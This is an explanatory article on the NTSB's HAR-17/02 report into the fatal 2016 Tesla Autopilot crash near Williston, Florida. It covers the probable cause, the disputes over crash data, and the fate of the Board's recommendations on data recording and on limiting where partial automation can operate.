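# The NTSB report on the 2016 Tesla Autopilot crash near Williston, Florida (HAR-17/02)

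## The crash and the data investigators worked from

*Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. Joshua Brown, the driver of a Tesla Model S, died when the car hit a truck turning across its path. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance suite, was steering the car and controlling its speed at the time. The NTSB adopted the report, numbered HAR-17/02, on 12 September 2017. It attributed the crash to failures by both drivers and named Autopilot's design as a contributing cause.

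The Williston crash was the first fatal crash of a partly automated car that the Board investigated. In March 2026 the Board was still calling for some of the remedies it had sought after Williston, in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), its report on two crashes of Ford cars.

### The Board, the regulator and Autopilot

The NTSB investigates transport accidents, determines their probable causes and issues safety recommendations. It cannot regulate or order a recall, and recipients may decline its recommendations. It does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

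The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an agency of the US Department of Transportation, writes the federal safety standards for vehicles and can seek the recall of defective ones. Many vehicle systems have no federal standard, though. Manufacturers design and test new technology and decide when to sell it, and NHTSA may write a standard once the technology has matured. Electronic stability control, which reduces loss of traction, began to appear on new cars in the 1990s but became mandatory on light vehicles only in September 2011. In 2016, Autopilot was early in that process.

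Engineers classify such systems on a scale from SAE International, a standards body, that runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. From Level 3 upward, the system watches the road. NHTSA's automated-vehicle policy of September 2016 focused on Levels 3 to 5 and gave no performance guidance specific to Level 2.

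Autopilot is a Level 2 system because two of its components work together. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a speed the driver sets, brakes to keep a chosen distance behind a slower vehicle, and accelerates again when the lane clears. Autosteer keeps the car within its lane. It needs visible lane markings, and the driver can switch it on only when the cruise control is running. The Model S also had forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which are crash-avoidance systems separate from Autopilot.

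### The crash

Brown, who was 40 and travelled often for work, had finished a job in Cedar Key, Florida, and set off at 3:55 p.m. for the next one in North Carolina. Autopilot was active for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. Just over six minutes before the crash, the car slowed almost to a stop, apparently at a junction in Bronson, and Brown took manual control. He soon switched Autosteer back on and continued east on US Highway 27A, which becomes a four-lane divided highway about a mile past the junction.

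At 4:34:21 p.m. the driver raised the set cruise speed to 74 mph, 9 mph above the speed limit. The car recorded no further input from him before the collision 1 minute 51 seconds later. At 74 mph, a car travels more than two miles in that time.

About five miles west of Williston, a local road, NE 140th Court, meets the highway. A westbound Freightliner truck with a refrigerated semitrailer turned left there, across the two eastbound lanes. The weather was clear, the road was dry, and the sun was high behind the Tesla. A motorist following the truck told investigators that he saw the Tesla come over a crest before the truck began its turn, and that he thought the Tesla's driver would need to slow down. Then the trailer blocked his view, and he heard the crash.

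The Tesla struck the right side of the trailer at 74 mph. The trailer's bottom edge was at least 3.5 inches lower than the tops of the car's headrests, so it sheared off the roof as the car passed underneath. Brown, who was wearing his seat belt, died of head injuries. The airbags did not deploy at this point, most likely because the car lost so little speed.

What remained of the car ran off the right side of the road, through a drainage culvert and two wire fences. It hit and broke a utility pole 8.4 seconds after the first impact, which set off the airbags, and came to rest in the front yard of a house. It had travelled about 910 feet since striking the trailer. The truck driver was unhurt.

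Neither Brown nor the car applied the brakes before or during the collision, and the steering angle barely changed on the approach. Investigators found no tire marks on the road before the point of impact. The collision warning and emergency braking were enabled but did not activate, and the car's data contained no sign that any of its systems had detected the truck.

### A late start

Tesla notified NHTSA of the crash, and on 28 June 2016 NHTSA opened a defect investigation into Autopilot and automatic emergency braking on the Tesla Model S and Model X. The Board learned of the crash through that investigation and sent its own team on 13 July, 67 days after Brown's death.

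NHTSA examined whether the systems worked as Tesla had designed them, and it closed its inquiry in January 2017 without identifying a defect. The Board instead investigated why the crash had happened, which led it to examine how drivers used Autopilot and what the design allowed them to do.

The delay deprived the Board of evidence, mainly about the truck. The tractor unit was already back in service, and NTSB investigators never examined it. Moving it the day after the crash had also made some of the engine controller's crash data unavailable. The owner had sold the semitrailer to a salvage yard, where investigators inspected it on 14 July. The truck driver refused to be interviewed. Because of the late launch, the Board at first treated the case as a field investigation, but its team concluded at the scene that a complete investigation, including a crash reconstruction, was still possible.

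The evidence from the car was in better condition. Tesla had sent representatives to Ocala, Florida, to help the Florida Highway Patrol download the car's data. Tesla and the Highway Patrol then became the two parties to the Board's investigation, meaning outside organizations that formally take part in it.

### What the car recorded

A Model S continually writes data to a removable memory card in its electronic control unit. It samples some values at a fixed rate and logs others only when a system changes state, with a timestamp from a GPS-derived clock. The card typically keeps this record for the life of the car. The car also uploads its data to Tesla wirelessly from time to time, but anything stored since the last upload exists only in the car.

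Tesla gave the NTSB data on 53 variables and text relating to 42 error messages, covering the 42 hours before the crash. A Model S typically records its speed, steering angle, accelerator position, brake use, the state of its automated systems and the distance to any vehicle ahead. The data let investigators follow the last two minutes closely. The cruise control detected no vehicle ahead for the final 1 minute 35 seconds. About 9.7 seconds before impact, motor demand began to fall because the car had started down a gentle slope. The data also showed how rarely Brown's hands were on the wheel, and the Board based much of its criticism of Autopilot on that record.

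Investigators recovered images from the car's camera, but these had no timestamps and came from an unrelated earlier event. Tesla could not supply the car's route, so investigators inferred it from the starting point, the few roads available, and the recorded speeds and turns.

Access to the data was a larger difficulty because the car had no event data recorder, the device that stores a vehicle's speed and other basic values around the moment of a crash. No rule required one. The federal regulation on these recorders, known as Part 563, applies only if a manufacturer chooses to install one. It specifies what the device must store and requires a commercially available tool for reading it. NHTSA estimated that about 92 percent of light vehicles from model year 2010 had a recorder that met the standard, so crash investigators could normally read one without the manufacturer's help. Nobody sold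 a tool for reading the Tesla's control unit, so the Board had to rely on Tesla and its proprietary software to retrieve and interpret the data.

A standard recorder would not have been enough either. Part 563 lists 15 data elements, chosen more than a decade before the report, and the Board thought they could not show even who or what was controlling an automated vehicle when it crashed. The car's own record was much more detailed, but Tesla, whose product was under investigation, held that data.

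The figures on when Autopilot was active and what it detected came only from Tesla. Some of the physical evidence matches the company's data. The lack of tire marks, for example, is consistent with nobody braking. The Board did not accuse Tesla of withholding or altering anything.

### Three findings and three recommendations

Three of the report's 13 findings deal with this problem. Finding 10 is that nobody can analyze or verify data from highly automated systems after a crash without the manufacturer's involvement. Finding 11 is that a standardized set of retrievable data is needed to allow independent assessment of vehicles with these systems and help improve them.

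In Finding 12, the NTSB reasoned that researchers need reliable information about the whole fleet to judge whether automated systems make driving safer, including which systems are on the road and how many miles people drive with them switched on. Without the mileage, researchers can't calculate a crash rate to compare with that of ordinary driving.

Three recommendations followed:

- H-17-37 asked the Department of Transportation to define the data needed to understand an automated system's part in a crash. These had to include the vehicle's control status and the frequency and duration of control actions.
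- H-17-39 asked NHTSA to use those definitions as a benchmark for new vehicles with automated control systems, and to see that its own regulators and NTSB investigators could readily obtain the data.
- H-17-40 asked NHTSA to define a standard reporting format and to require manufacturers to report incidents, crashes and miles driven with the systems in use.

H-17-39 could go nowhere until the Department had acted on H-17-37, since there would be no definitions to apply.

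### NHTSA's reply and the Standing General Order

NHTSA (2018) replied on 7 February, for the Department as well as itself, in a letter to the Board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt. Three days after the Board adopted its report, the agency had asked SAE International to help develop an industry standard for crash data, and the two met that November. NHTSA thought voluntary compliance was the best course until the industry agreed on standard data elements. Its guidance already encouraged companies to collect crash data and be able to share them with the authorities. That guidance was written for Levels 3 to 5, although NHTSA noted that parts of it could apply at any level.

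On H-17-40, NHTSA agreed in the letter only to investigate whether a standard format was needed, and it did not address compulsory reporting. It asked the Board to classify all three recommendations as "Open—Acceptable Response". In 2020 the Board instead classified them as "Open—Unacceptable Response", saying that neither the Department nor NHTSA had begun appropriate action.

NHTSA made crash reporting mandatory the following year. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Orders Crash Reporting for ADAS and Automated Driving System Equipped Vehicles* (30 June 2021) covered the agency's announcement of a Standing General Order directed at manufacturers and operators. For Level 2 cars, the order requires a report if the system was in use within 30 seconds of a crash and the crash involved a death, a person taken to hospital, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, a deployed airbag, or a vehicle towed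 away.

The order originally gave companies one day to report the most serious Level 2 crashes after learning of them, and since June 2025 it has given them five. The law firm Sidley's summary, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the 2025 amendment as significantly easing some duties but keeping the order's basic structure. The order was then due to expire in April 2026, and according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, the agency planned a rule to make it permanent. NHTSA also sought to extend the collection of reports. The product-testing organization Consumer Reports told the agency in its comments that mandatory incident reporting remained essential to oversight.

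The order did much of what the Board asked for in recommendation H-17-40, but it did not require mileage reports. In its 2026 Federal Register notice, NHTSA described the reporting obligations as specific to crashes. The need identified in finding 12 therefore remains, because the order produces a count of crashes without the mileage to compare it with.

The count also has problems. The NTSB found that Tesla filed 2,439 Level 2 reports between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85 percent of the total. Two other automakers filed 99 and 60, and the remaining 17 filed at most 31 each. Yet among a group of large manufacturers that did not include Tesla, more than half of model-year 2023 vehicles were equipped for Level 2 driving.

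Much of the gap probably comes from differences in how companies find out about crashes. Tesla learned of 83 percent of its reported incidents through telematics, the data that cars transmit to their maker. Ford's telematics programs were not built to detect reportable crashes, and the company learned of its two fatal crashes of 2024 from a post on an online forum and from an NTSB inquiry. The Board concluded that the database likely undercounts Level 2 crashes, so Tesla's 85 percent is a poor guide to its true share. NHTSA has also acknowledged that companies reporting under earlier versions of the order sometimes filed Level 2 systems as fully automated ones, and vice versa.

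### Where the recommendations stand

Less has changed in data recording, which recommendations H-17-37 and H-17-39 addressed. In December 2024, NHTSA amended Part 563 to require event data recorders to store 20 seconds of data instead of 5, at ten samples a second instead of two. The amendment added nothing about automation, although the Board had urged NHTSA to include it. NHTSA's fall 2024 regulatory agenda contained a first step toward a rule on data from partial automation, but the agency dropped that plan in 2025.

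The European Union has gone further and, since July 2024, has required every new passenger car to carry a recorder that stores the state of its safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. The rule does not mention partial automation by name, but the Board judged that it would in effect capture Level 2 data because it covers adaptive cruise control and automatic lane steering.

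In its report of 31 March 2026, the Board found that inaction by the Department and NHTSA "continues to enable non-standardized and inconsistent data collection", which hinders both crash investigations and NHTSA's own search for defects (Finding 14). The Board classified recommendations H-17-37, H-17-39 and H-17-40 as "Closed—Unacceptable Action/Superseded", meaning that it considers the response to them inadequate and no longer pursues them in their original form.

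A single new recommendation, H-26-3, supersedes all three. It skips the stage of defining parameters and asks NHTSA to amend Part 563 directly, so that every new passenger vehicle capable of Level 2 driving records, at a minimum:

- whether the system was available;
- whether it engaged or refused to activate;
- what alerts the driver received;
- any faults in the automation and its supporting safety systems.

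The Board introduced H-26-3 and gave it the status "Open—Unacceptable Response" in the same report. In a companion recommendation, H-26-2, the Board asks NHTSA to require telematics that would notify manufacturers of reportable crashes. In letters dated 14 April, the NTSB (2026) asked the agency to reply to both recommendations within 90 days. None of the six new recommendations in the 2026 report repeats the request for miles driven.

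## How the Board assigned the cause

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the truck driver's failure to yield the right of way, combined with Brown's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation", which explained why he did not react to the truck. The Board also named Autopilot's "operational design" as a contributing cause, since it allowed Brown to disengage from driving for long periods and to use the automation in ways that went against Tesla's guidance and warnings.

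Overreliance means trusting an automated system to do more than it can, and so failing to supervise it. In the Board's wording, Autopilot's design contributed to the collision only by contributing to Brown's overreliance. The Board did not list Autopilot's failure to detect the truck as a cause. Tesla had not designed the system to identify a vehicle crossing the car's path, and the Board treated this as a known limit (Finding 3).

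### What the ranking means

The report does not explain how the members sorted probable causes from contributing ones. The order seems to follow how directly each factor led to the collision, and it is a poor guide to the factors' importance. The crash would not have happened if the truck driver had waited, and probably would not have happened if Brown had been watching the road. If the car had not allowed Autopilot to run on a highway with cross traffic, Brown would have had to steer and would have been more likely to see the truck.

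The NTSB sometimes lists another factor before the driver in its probable cause statements. After a later Tesla crash in Mountain View, California, it listed the Autopilot system first.

The Board's recommendations also do not follow its ranking of causes. It issued seven new recommendations, all about automated driving, to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA, carmakers and two trade associations. None deals with the conduct of truck drivers or motorists, even though the Board named failures by the truck driver and the Tesla driver as the probable cause.

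The ranking has no legal force either, since the Board does not assign fault. Federal law bars the use of any part of a Board report in a suit for damages (49 U.S.C. § 1154(b)). If Brown's family had sued Tesla, they could not have shown a jury the Board's criticism of Autopilot, and Tesla could not have shown the jury the finding against the truck driver. In June 2017 the family's lawyer, Jack Landskroner, said they had taken no legal action against Tesla (Fortune, 2017). In September neither he nor Tesla would say whether there had been a settlement.

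### The truck driver's failure to yield

The truck driver was turning left across oncoming traffic and had a duty to yield to the Tesla. In December 2016 the Florida Highway Patrol cited him for failing to yield, a noncriminal traffic violation. The motorist behind him had seen the Tesla come over the crest before the truck began its turn, so the car was already in view.

Nothing about the road gave the truck driver a reason to hurry. The median opening was large enough for his 72-foot truck to wait in. He had 1,132 feet of clear view, more than the 842 feet that highway guidelines recommend for a truck turning left across a road of this design speed.

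The truck driver made no statement to the police. According to slides that NHTSA presented in 2018, he at first told the agency's crash investigators that he "did not see" the Tesla. The Board gave a reason for Brown's inattention but did not explain why the truck driver failed to yield.

### How much time the drivers had

The crest west of the intersection limited how early the two drivers could see each other. Investigators used the state's highway profile data to calculate a sight distance of 1,132 feet, measured from the area of impact. Dividing by the Tesla's speed gives the time available:

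- 74 mph × 5,280 feet per mile ÷ 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 108.5 feet per second
- 1,132 feet ÷ 108.5 feet per second ≈ 10.4 seconds

The NTSB wrote that both drivers could have had "up to 10.4 seconds" to observe and respond. This is an upper bound because it counts from when either driver could first have seen the other and assumes that both were looking. It also uses a truck driver's eye height. Brown sat lower and could see slightly less far, but the Board found that this made no appreciable difference.

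More importantly, the truck was not a hazard to Brown for all of that time. When the Tesla came over the crest, the truck was still in its turn lane, stopped or moving very slowly. A driver has no reason to brake for a truck that is waiting to turn. Brown's time to react began when the truck started to cross, and nobody recorded that moment.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the report that closed its defect investigation, gives a more cautious figure from the agency's own reconstruction. The truck should have been visible to Brown for at least seven seconds, which was still enough time to stop. The Tesla would have been about 760 feet away, and a car braking at 0.5 g, the most that Tesla's cruise control applies, stops from 74 mph in about 365 feet. Brown would have had more than three and a half seconds to notice the truck and begin braking. In a separate crash investigation, NHTSA also concluded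 that he had a clear view and sufficient time.

The arithmetic therefore supports Finding 2, that either driver had time to prevent the crash. But the Board publicly overstated how much time they had. Fortune's *Tesla’s Autopilot Played a ‘Major Role’ in Fatal 2016 Crash* (2017) reports that the Board said at its September meeting that the drivers had "at least 10 seconds" to respond to each other. Ten seconds was actually the maximum.

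### What the Board ruled out

Finding 1 lists the factors the Board excluded. The Board found no evidence that either driver was fatigued, that alcohol or drugs impaired Brown, or that a mechanical fault or the design of the highway contributed to the crash. The junction met none of the five applicable criteria for a traffic signal. The truck driver had talked on the phone 15 times while driving that day, but the last call ended at 4:11 p.m., about 25 minutes before the crash.

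Finding 1 rules out phone use as a factor only for the truck driver. Brown's phone records show no calls or texts near the time of the crash, and investigators found no evidence that he was using any of his devices, but his phone and one of his laptops were too damaged for a conclusive examination.

The Board also considered whether side guards on the trailer, which US rules did not require, would have saved Brown by stopping the car from sliding underneath. It thought this unlikely. Tests of such guards typically take place at 35 mph, less than half the Tesla's speed.

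The truck driver's marijuana use was harder to assess. Paramedics drew his blood about an hour and a half after the crash, and a federal laboratory measured 3.1 nanograms per milliliter of THC, the drug's main psychoactive compound. A single reading at that level can result from very different patterns of use. In one experiment the Board cited, six volunteers averaged 84 nanograms shortly after they began smoking and 1.2 nanograms three hours after starting. In another, some chronic users still had up to 2 nanograms after as many as seven days without the drug.

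The Board concluded in Finding 4 that the evidence could not establish the truck driver's level of impairment, if any. It did not know when he had last used marijuana, or whether he had smoked or eaten it, so it could not determine his condition at 4:36 p.m. He had spent more than 90 minutes with officers and first responders, and the Highway Patrol recorded no sign of impairment. Federal rules required his employer to test him for drugs and alcohol after a fatal crash, but his employer was his own one-truck company, which arranged no test.

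### How well "overreliance" stands

Brown's inattention is easier to establish than the reason for it. He did not react to a large truck in plain view, and he gave the car no input for nearly two minutes before the impact. The car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes he used Autopilot. That figure is much weaker evidence than his failure to react to the truck, because a driver can watch the road without touching the wheel, and the Board called wheel contact a poor measure of attention.

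The Board attributed Brown's inattention to overreliance, but it also found, in Finding 8, that investigators "could not determine from the available evidence the reason for his inattention". The two statements are compatible if Finding 8 refers to the immediate distraction, such as a screen or a daydream, and overreliance is the attitude that made Brown willing to stop watching, but the report does not draw that distinction.

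The Board inferred that Brown relied too much on Autopilot because he used it on roads it was not designed for and drove for long periods with his hands off the wheel. It reasoned that he "either did not know of or did not heed" the guidance in the owner's manual. In Finding 7, the Board went further and concluded that his pattern of use indicated both overreliance and "a lack of understanding of system limitations". The evidence does not show that he misunderstood the limits, because a driver who understood them and took the risk anyway would have produced the same data.

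There is some reason to think that Brown did understand the car's limitations. In a statement released by their law firm (Landskroner Grieco Merriman, 2017), his family described him as a passionate student of the car who answered questions about its limitations at gatherings in a Tesla store. They said that in his YouTube videos he stressed that the car was not autonomous and that the driver had to pay attention.

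"Overreliance" fairly describes what Brown did, since he left the car unsupervised on a road where it needed supervision. It is a much less certain description of what he believed, but the contributing cause does not depend on his beliefs. In an ordinary car, a driver who stops steering soon drifts out of the lane and has to pay attention again. Autosteer removed that check, regardless of what was occupying Brown.

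### The meeting of 12 September 2017

Sumwalt, the Board's chairman, opened the public meeting by warning drivers that no self-driving cars were on sale, despite "all the messages out there" about autonomous vehicles (Associated Press, in The Washington Times, 2017). He added that the systems then available supplemented human drivers and did not replace them.

He then criticized Tesla more sharply than the formal text does. He said that "operational limitations" in the Model S had played a "major role" in the crash and that "system safeguards were lacking". He said Tesla had let the driver use Autopilot outside the environment the company designed it for, and the system gave the driver "far too much leeway" to divert his attention. *Investigators fault driver in Tesla Autopilot crash* (Lowy, 2017), an Associated Press story, also quotes Sumwalt as saying that the system "worked as designed".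 He thought that manufacturers should be able to use GPS maps to keep such systems off unsuitable roads.

None of this contradicts the probable cause, but the emphasis differs. In the formal text, the two drivers' failures caused the crash, and the design contributed to one of those failures. In a written statement that appeared in *NTSB*, an article in the workplace-safety magazine EHS Today, Sumwalt wrote that the "combined effects" of human error and design had produced a collision "that should not have happened". News coverage split in the same way. The Associated Press reported in its headline that investigators had faulted the driver, while Fortune ran a Reuters story under a headline attributing the "major role" to Autopilot.

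### Hart's concurring statement

Two days after the meeting, Board member Christopher Hart filed a concurring statement, and Sumwalt joined it. Hart agreed with the whole report, including the probable cause. He added an explanation of how Tesla came to build a system so easy to misuse.

Hart wrote that airlines and aircraft makers had at first automated tasks because they had the technology to do it. They learned that automating "because we can" does not necessarily make people and machines work better together, and they began to design for the combined performance of both. He considered the Williston crash an example of the earlier mistake of automating "without adequate consideration of the human element".

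Hart thought Tesla had relied too heavily on the owner's manual. He wrote that very few owners read the manual, that those who do may forget or ignore it, and that some owners will deliberately test how far they can push an impressive car. The manual was also ambiguous. It said Autosteer was for use only on "highways and limited-access roads", and US Highway 27A is arguably a highway. This weakens the Board's claim that Brown used the system in ways inconsistent with Tesla's guidance, although another passage in the manual specified highways with entry and exit ramps. Hart concluded that the car itself should restrict where the system works and not leave that decision to the driver.

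Hart also objected to the name "Autopilot". He wrote that airline pilots know they still have a crucial role when an autopilot is flying, but members of the public may conclude from the name that they "need not pay any attention" to driving. The Board did not criticize the name in any of the report's 13 findings, so this objection is only Hart's and Sumwalt's.

Hart's last concern was what the car did if a driver never responded to its warnings. Autopilot would eventually stop the car in its lane, where faster traffic could hit it. He called for a "graceful exit" from such situations and asked whether designers should avoid them if no such exit existed.

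### The replies of Tesla and the Brown family

Tesla said it appreciated the Board's analysis and would evaluate the recommendations. It promised to remain "extremely clear" with customers that Autopilot was not a fully self-driving technology. It also maintained that "Autopilot significantly increases safety," citing an earlier government study.

The study was evidently NHTSA's closing report of January 2017. Using data from Tesla, NHTSA had calculated that the rate of crashes with airbag deployment fell by almost 40 percent after Autosteer was installed. The comparison covered all the miles the cars travelled before and after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on, so it could not isolate the effect of using the system. *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), by the consultancy Quality Control Systems Corp., later disputed the figure.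 Even a sound figure would not have refuted the Board's finding, because a system can prevent crashes overall and still have a design that contributed to this one.

The Brown family defended both the driver and the company in a statement on 11 September, the day before the meeting, responding to evidence the Board had already published. They rejected the idea that the car had killed their son. They said there was "a small window of time" in which neither he nor the car detected the truck. They accepted that new technology carries risks, and wrote that "zero tolerance for deaths would totally stop innovation and improvements".

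Brown's family also corrected press reports about the crash. Some outlets had claimed that Brown was travelling at well over 100 mph, but the cruise control was set at 74. Some had reported that he was watching a Harry Potter film. The family said that nobody had found such a film in the car, or a video device that could play one, and that witnesses at the scene had confirmed that no film was playing. The Board had found no evidence of a film either, but the family's claim about devices was too broad, because investigators had recovered a laptop and a phone from the car.

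News reports had also implied that Brown ignored seven reminders to hold the wheel. The family replied that he must have answered each one, because otherwise the car would have slowed and stopped. The data support the family's account. Six of the seven visual warnings led to a chime, and none progressed to the second, louder chime. But the car detected his hands only seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or an average of less than four seconds each time. Brown was responding to the prompts but not keeping his hands on the wheel, although the manual required him to.

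### Why NHTSA found no defect

When the Board faulted Autopilot's design, NHTSA had already closed its investigation of 43,781 Tesla cars without identifying a defect. The agencies could reach different conclusions because NHTSA had to decide whether the cars had a safety-related defect, the legal ground for a recall, while the Board could criticize a lawful design.

The NTSB and NHTSA agreed on emergency braking. NHTSA tested a Model S and a Mercedes C300 on a track. Both avoided most of the rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a target crossing or turning across its path. NHTSA also surveyed a dozen carmakers and found that none had designed its systems through model year 2016 to brake for crossing traffic, so Tesla's system was in line with the rest of the industry.

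The disagreement over misuse was partly one of judgment, because NHTSA could not simply dismiss the crash as driver error. Under a 1975 appeals court ruling in a case against General Motors, an unreasonable risk from foreseeable misuse by owners can count as a defect. NHTSA described a distraction of more than seven seconds as "uncommon, but foreseeable". It ordered Tesla to disclose which kinds of misuse the company had considered, and learned that engineers had anticipated drivers who stopped paying attention, fell asleep or used Autopilot outside its preferred conditions.

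NHTSA concluded that Tesla's safeguards appeared to have dealt with any unreasonable risk from such misuse. It noted that Tesla had strengthened the warnings in a software update after the crash. It also noted that Autopilot would run on any type of road, but did not treat this as a defect. The Board examined the same two features, driver monitoring and the lack of road restrictions, and based its contributing cause on them.

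NHTSA's conclusion was also narrower than "no defect" suggests. The agency wrote that closing the case "does not constitute a finding by NHTSA that no safety-related defect exists". Its investigation did not cover the name "Autopilot". In June 2022 NHTSA expanded a later investigation of Autopilot to examine how the system might increase risk by "undermining the effectiveness of the driver's supervision", which is close to the question the Board had asked about Williston.

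## Autopilot on roads it was not designed for

Autopilot's lack of road restrictions mattered at Williston because the system could not reliably detect a vehicle crossing its path. Limited-access roads, such as interstates, have no cross traffic because drivers enter and leave only by ramps. US Highway 27A has intersections, business entrances and private driveways, and vehicles regularly turn across it.

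An automated system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. The NTSB gave road type, location, lane markings, weather, speed and lighting as examples. It said that if a steering system like Autopilot cannot detect crossing traffic, the manufacturer could define the domain as limited-access roads and build the car so that the system will not switch on anywhere else. Tesla advised drivers about suitable roads but let them decide where to use Autopilot.

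### Why the car did not brake

The Model S monitored the road ahead with a camera and a long-range radar. According to NHTSA's 2017 closing report, the car would brake automatically only if data from both sensors agreed, and neither was well suited to detecting the trailer.

The camera's processor, a Mobileye EyeQ3 chip, classified objects using a large set of images of the rear ends of vehicles. The side of a trailer was not a true target in that set. Engineers had designed the radar to pick out vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, and the trailer was moving across the car's path.

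With the cruise control on, the car could also brake for an object that the camera detected but could not classify as a vehicle. This also required both the camera and the radar to detect the object. The car's data contain no sign that they did, so the cruise control held the car's speed and the car neither gave a warning nor braked, which is the basis for Finding 3.

Carmakers set such strict conditions to prevent false alarms, since a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash. A consortium of carmakers studied this trade-off with NHTSA sponsorship and published its final report in 2011. In its crossing-path tests, the target was in the sensors' field of view so briefly that the system usually recognized it very late or not at all. The researchers doubted that automatic braking for crossing-path crashes would reach the market soon, and suggested that other safety technologies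 might suit these crashes better.

NHTSA's track tests after the Williston crash gave a similar result. *A Test Track Evaluation of Tesla Model S and Mercedes C300* (Forkenbrock, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) describes two kinds of intersection test that the agency ran in Ohio in the summer of 2016. In one, an oncoming target turned left in front of the test car. In the other, the target crossed from the left at a four-way intersection. The testers timed some runs to end in a collision unless the car braked, and others in a near miss of about 1.6 feet. Neither the Tesla nor the Mercedes braked automatically in any of these runs.

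The tests did not reproduce the Williston crash. The cars travelled at 15 to 35 mph, less than half Brown's speed, and the target was a foam car about the size of a Smart ForTwo, not a 72-foot truck. Mercedes had stated in its manual that its braking system did not react to crossing traffic, while Tesla's manual did not specify whether its system could.

In its press release of 12 September 2017, the Board wrote that the system "could not" identify the truck, but in the final report it wrote "did not". The later wording is safer because the data show only what happened in one crash, and the provision for unclassified objects left some chance that the car would brake for a crossing vehicle.

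### A radio link between vehicles

The Board also supported vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) radio, which does not depend on cameras or radar. Vehicles with V2V broadcast their position, speed, heading and braking to one another, so a car can receive a warning about a truck that its own sensors have missed. The Board thought V2V might have affected the outcome at Williston. It cited a 2017 simulation study that estimated a V2V system designed for intersections could prevent 19 to 35 percent of straight crossing-path crashes if both vehicles had it.

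Finding 13 is that vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) technology will work best when every vehicle has it, and that this matters most for large trucks. Meeting that condition is the main difficulty. In January 2017, NHTSA proposed requiring V2V radios in new light vehicles but not heavy ones. Such a rule would have put a radio in a new Tesla but not in the truck.

The Board therefore repeated two recommendations first made after a 2012 collision between a school bus and a truck in New Jersey. In H-13-30, it asked NHTSA to set minimum performance standards for V2V and similar technology on all highway vehicles, and in H-13-31, to require the technology on all new highway vehicles. NHTSA replied in February 2018 that it had made no final decision on the rule for light vehicles. It said the needs of heavy vehicles were far more complicated and that it was starting new research on them.

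### The two roads of 7 May 2016

Even with a prompt rule, V2V would have taken years to spread through the vehicles on the road. Tesla could have limited where Autopilot worked much sooner, because its software already distinguished between types of road. Brown used two main roads that afternoon, and the software treated them differently:

| | State Road 24 | US Highway 27A at the crash site |
|---|---|---|
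| Layout | Two lanes, no center divider | Four lanes, median about 60 feet wide |
| Limited access | No | No |
| Tesla's classification | Non-preferred | Preferred |
| Speed limit | 60 mph | 65 mph |
| Highest cruise speed allowed | 65 mph | 90 mph |
| Autosteer available | Yes | Yes |

State Road 24 was classified as "non-preferred" because it had no center divider. A divider separates a car from oncoming traffic but does not stop a truck from crossing at an intersection, so the classification did not account for the hazard that killed Brown. On the road where he crashed, the software would have let him set a cruise speed 25 mph above the limit.

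Brown used Autopilot for most of his drive along State Road 24, an undivided road. For almost 29 minutes before he left that road, his cruise control was set to 70 mph, but the software limited the car to a lower speed there. The stretch of US-27A in Bronson where he switched Autosteer back on was also undivided.

The car identified the type of road from GPS, commercial map data and speed-limit signs read by its camera. Tesla used this information to cap the cruise speed but not to decide whether Autopilot should be available. Forkenbrock and colleagues noted that, for NHTSA's rear-end tests on a track, Tesla supplied a special version of the software without some of the GPS and road-classification restrictions in customers' cars. This is further evidence that location already affected how the software behaved.

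### What Tesla advised and what the car enforced

The NTSB divided Tesla's limits on Autopilot into hard constraints, which the car enforced, and soft constraints, which were warnings and instructions that a driver could ignore.

The hard constraints required the driver to wear a seat belt and required visible lane markings for Autosteer. The cruise control would not start below 18 mph unless there was a vehicle ahead. If the system could not detect the speed limit, it capped the cruise speed at 45 mph. A driver could exceed that cap by pressing the accelerator, but the car slowed again when the driver released it. The car also checked for hands on the wheel. None of these constraints blocked Autopilot based on the type of road.

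Tesla addressed road type in the owner's manual, where the 10-page section on driver assistance contained 16 warnings and 4 cautions. In that section, Tesla told drivers not to use the cruise control on city streets, or where traffic conditions were constantly changing and there were cyclists and pedestrians. Hart criticized the manual as ambiguous about Autosteer, since only one passage required the road to have entry and exit ramps.

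Tesla gave NHTSA yet another description of the intended roads, saying it had designed Autosteer for highways with a center divider and clear lane markings. The crash site fits that description but not the one that requires ramps.

The Board wrote that Brown could use Autopilot on roads "for which it was not intended to be used". That is well supported for State Road 24, which had neither a divider nor ramps. For the road where he died, the claim's accuracy depends on which of Tesla's descriptions is taken as the real limit. However, the inconsistency between those descriptions strengthens the case for a limit built into the car. Tesla would have had to settle on one definition before its engineers could program it, and drivers would not have had to interpret the manual.

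### The argument for Finding 5

Finding 5 is that the risk of misuse remains if automated systems do not restrict themselves to the conditions they are designed for. The 2016 federal policy applied the concept of an operational design domain mainly to Levels 3 to 5. The Board considered the concept just as important at Level 2, because Level 2 systems have more limitations. It also noted that cars could already determine whether a route was suitable. If a car has that information and still lets the driver switch the system on, the driver can use it where it is not safe.

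The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, had taken the same position in its November 2016 comments on the federal policy. It said that driving automation should "self-enforce" its domain and not rely on users to do so.

Three recommendations followed from the finding:

- H-17-41 asked the six companies then making Level 2 cars for the US market (Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo) to build in safeguards that limit each system to the conditions they designed it for.
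- H-17-38 asked NHTSA to develop a method of verifying that manufacturers had done this.
- H-17-43 asked two trade associations, the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers and the Association of Global Automakers, to tell their members how important such safeguards were. The Board wanted to reach companies that might sell Level 2 cars later.

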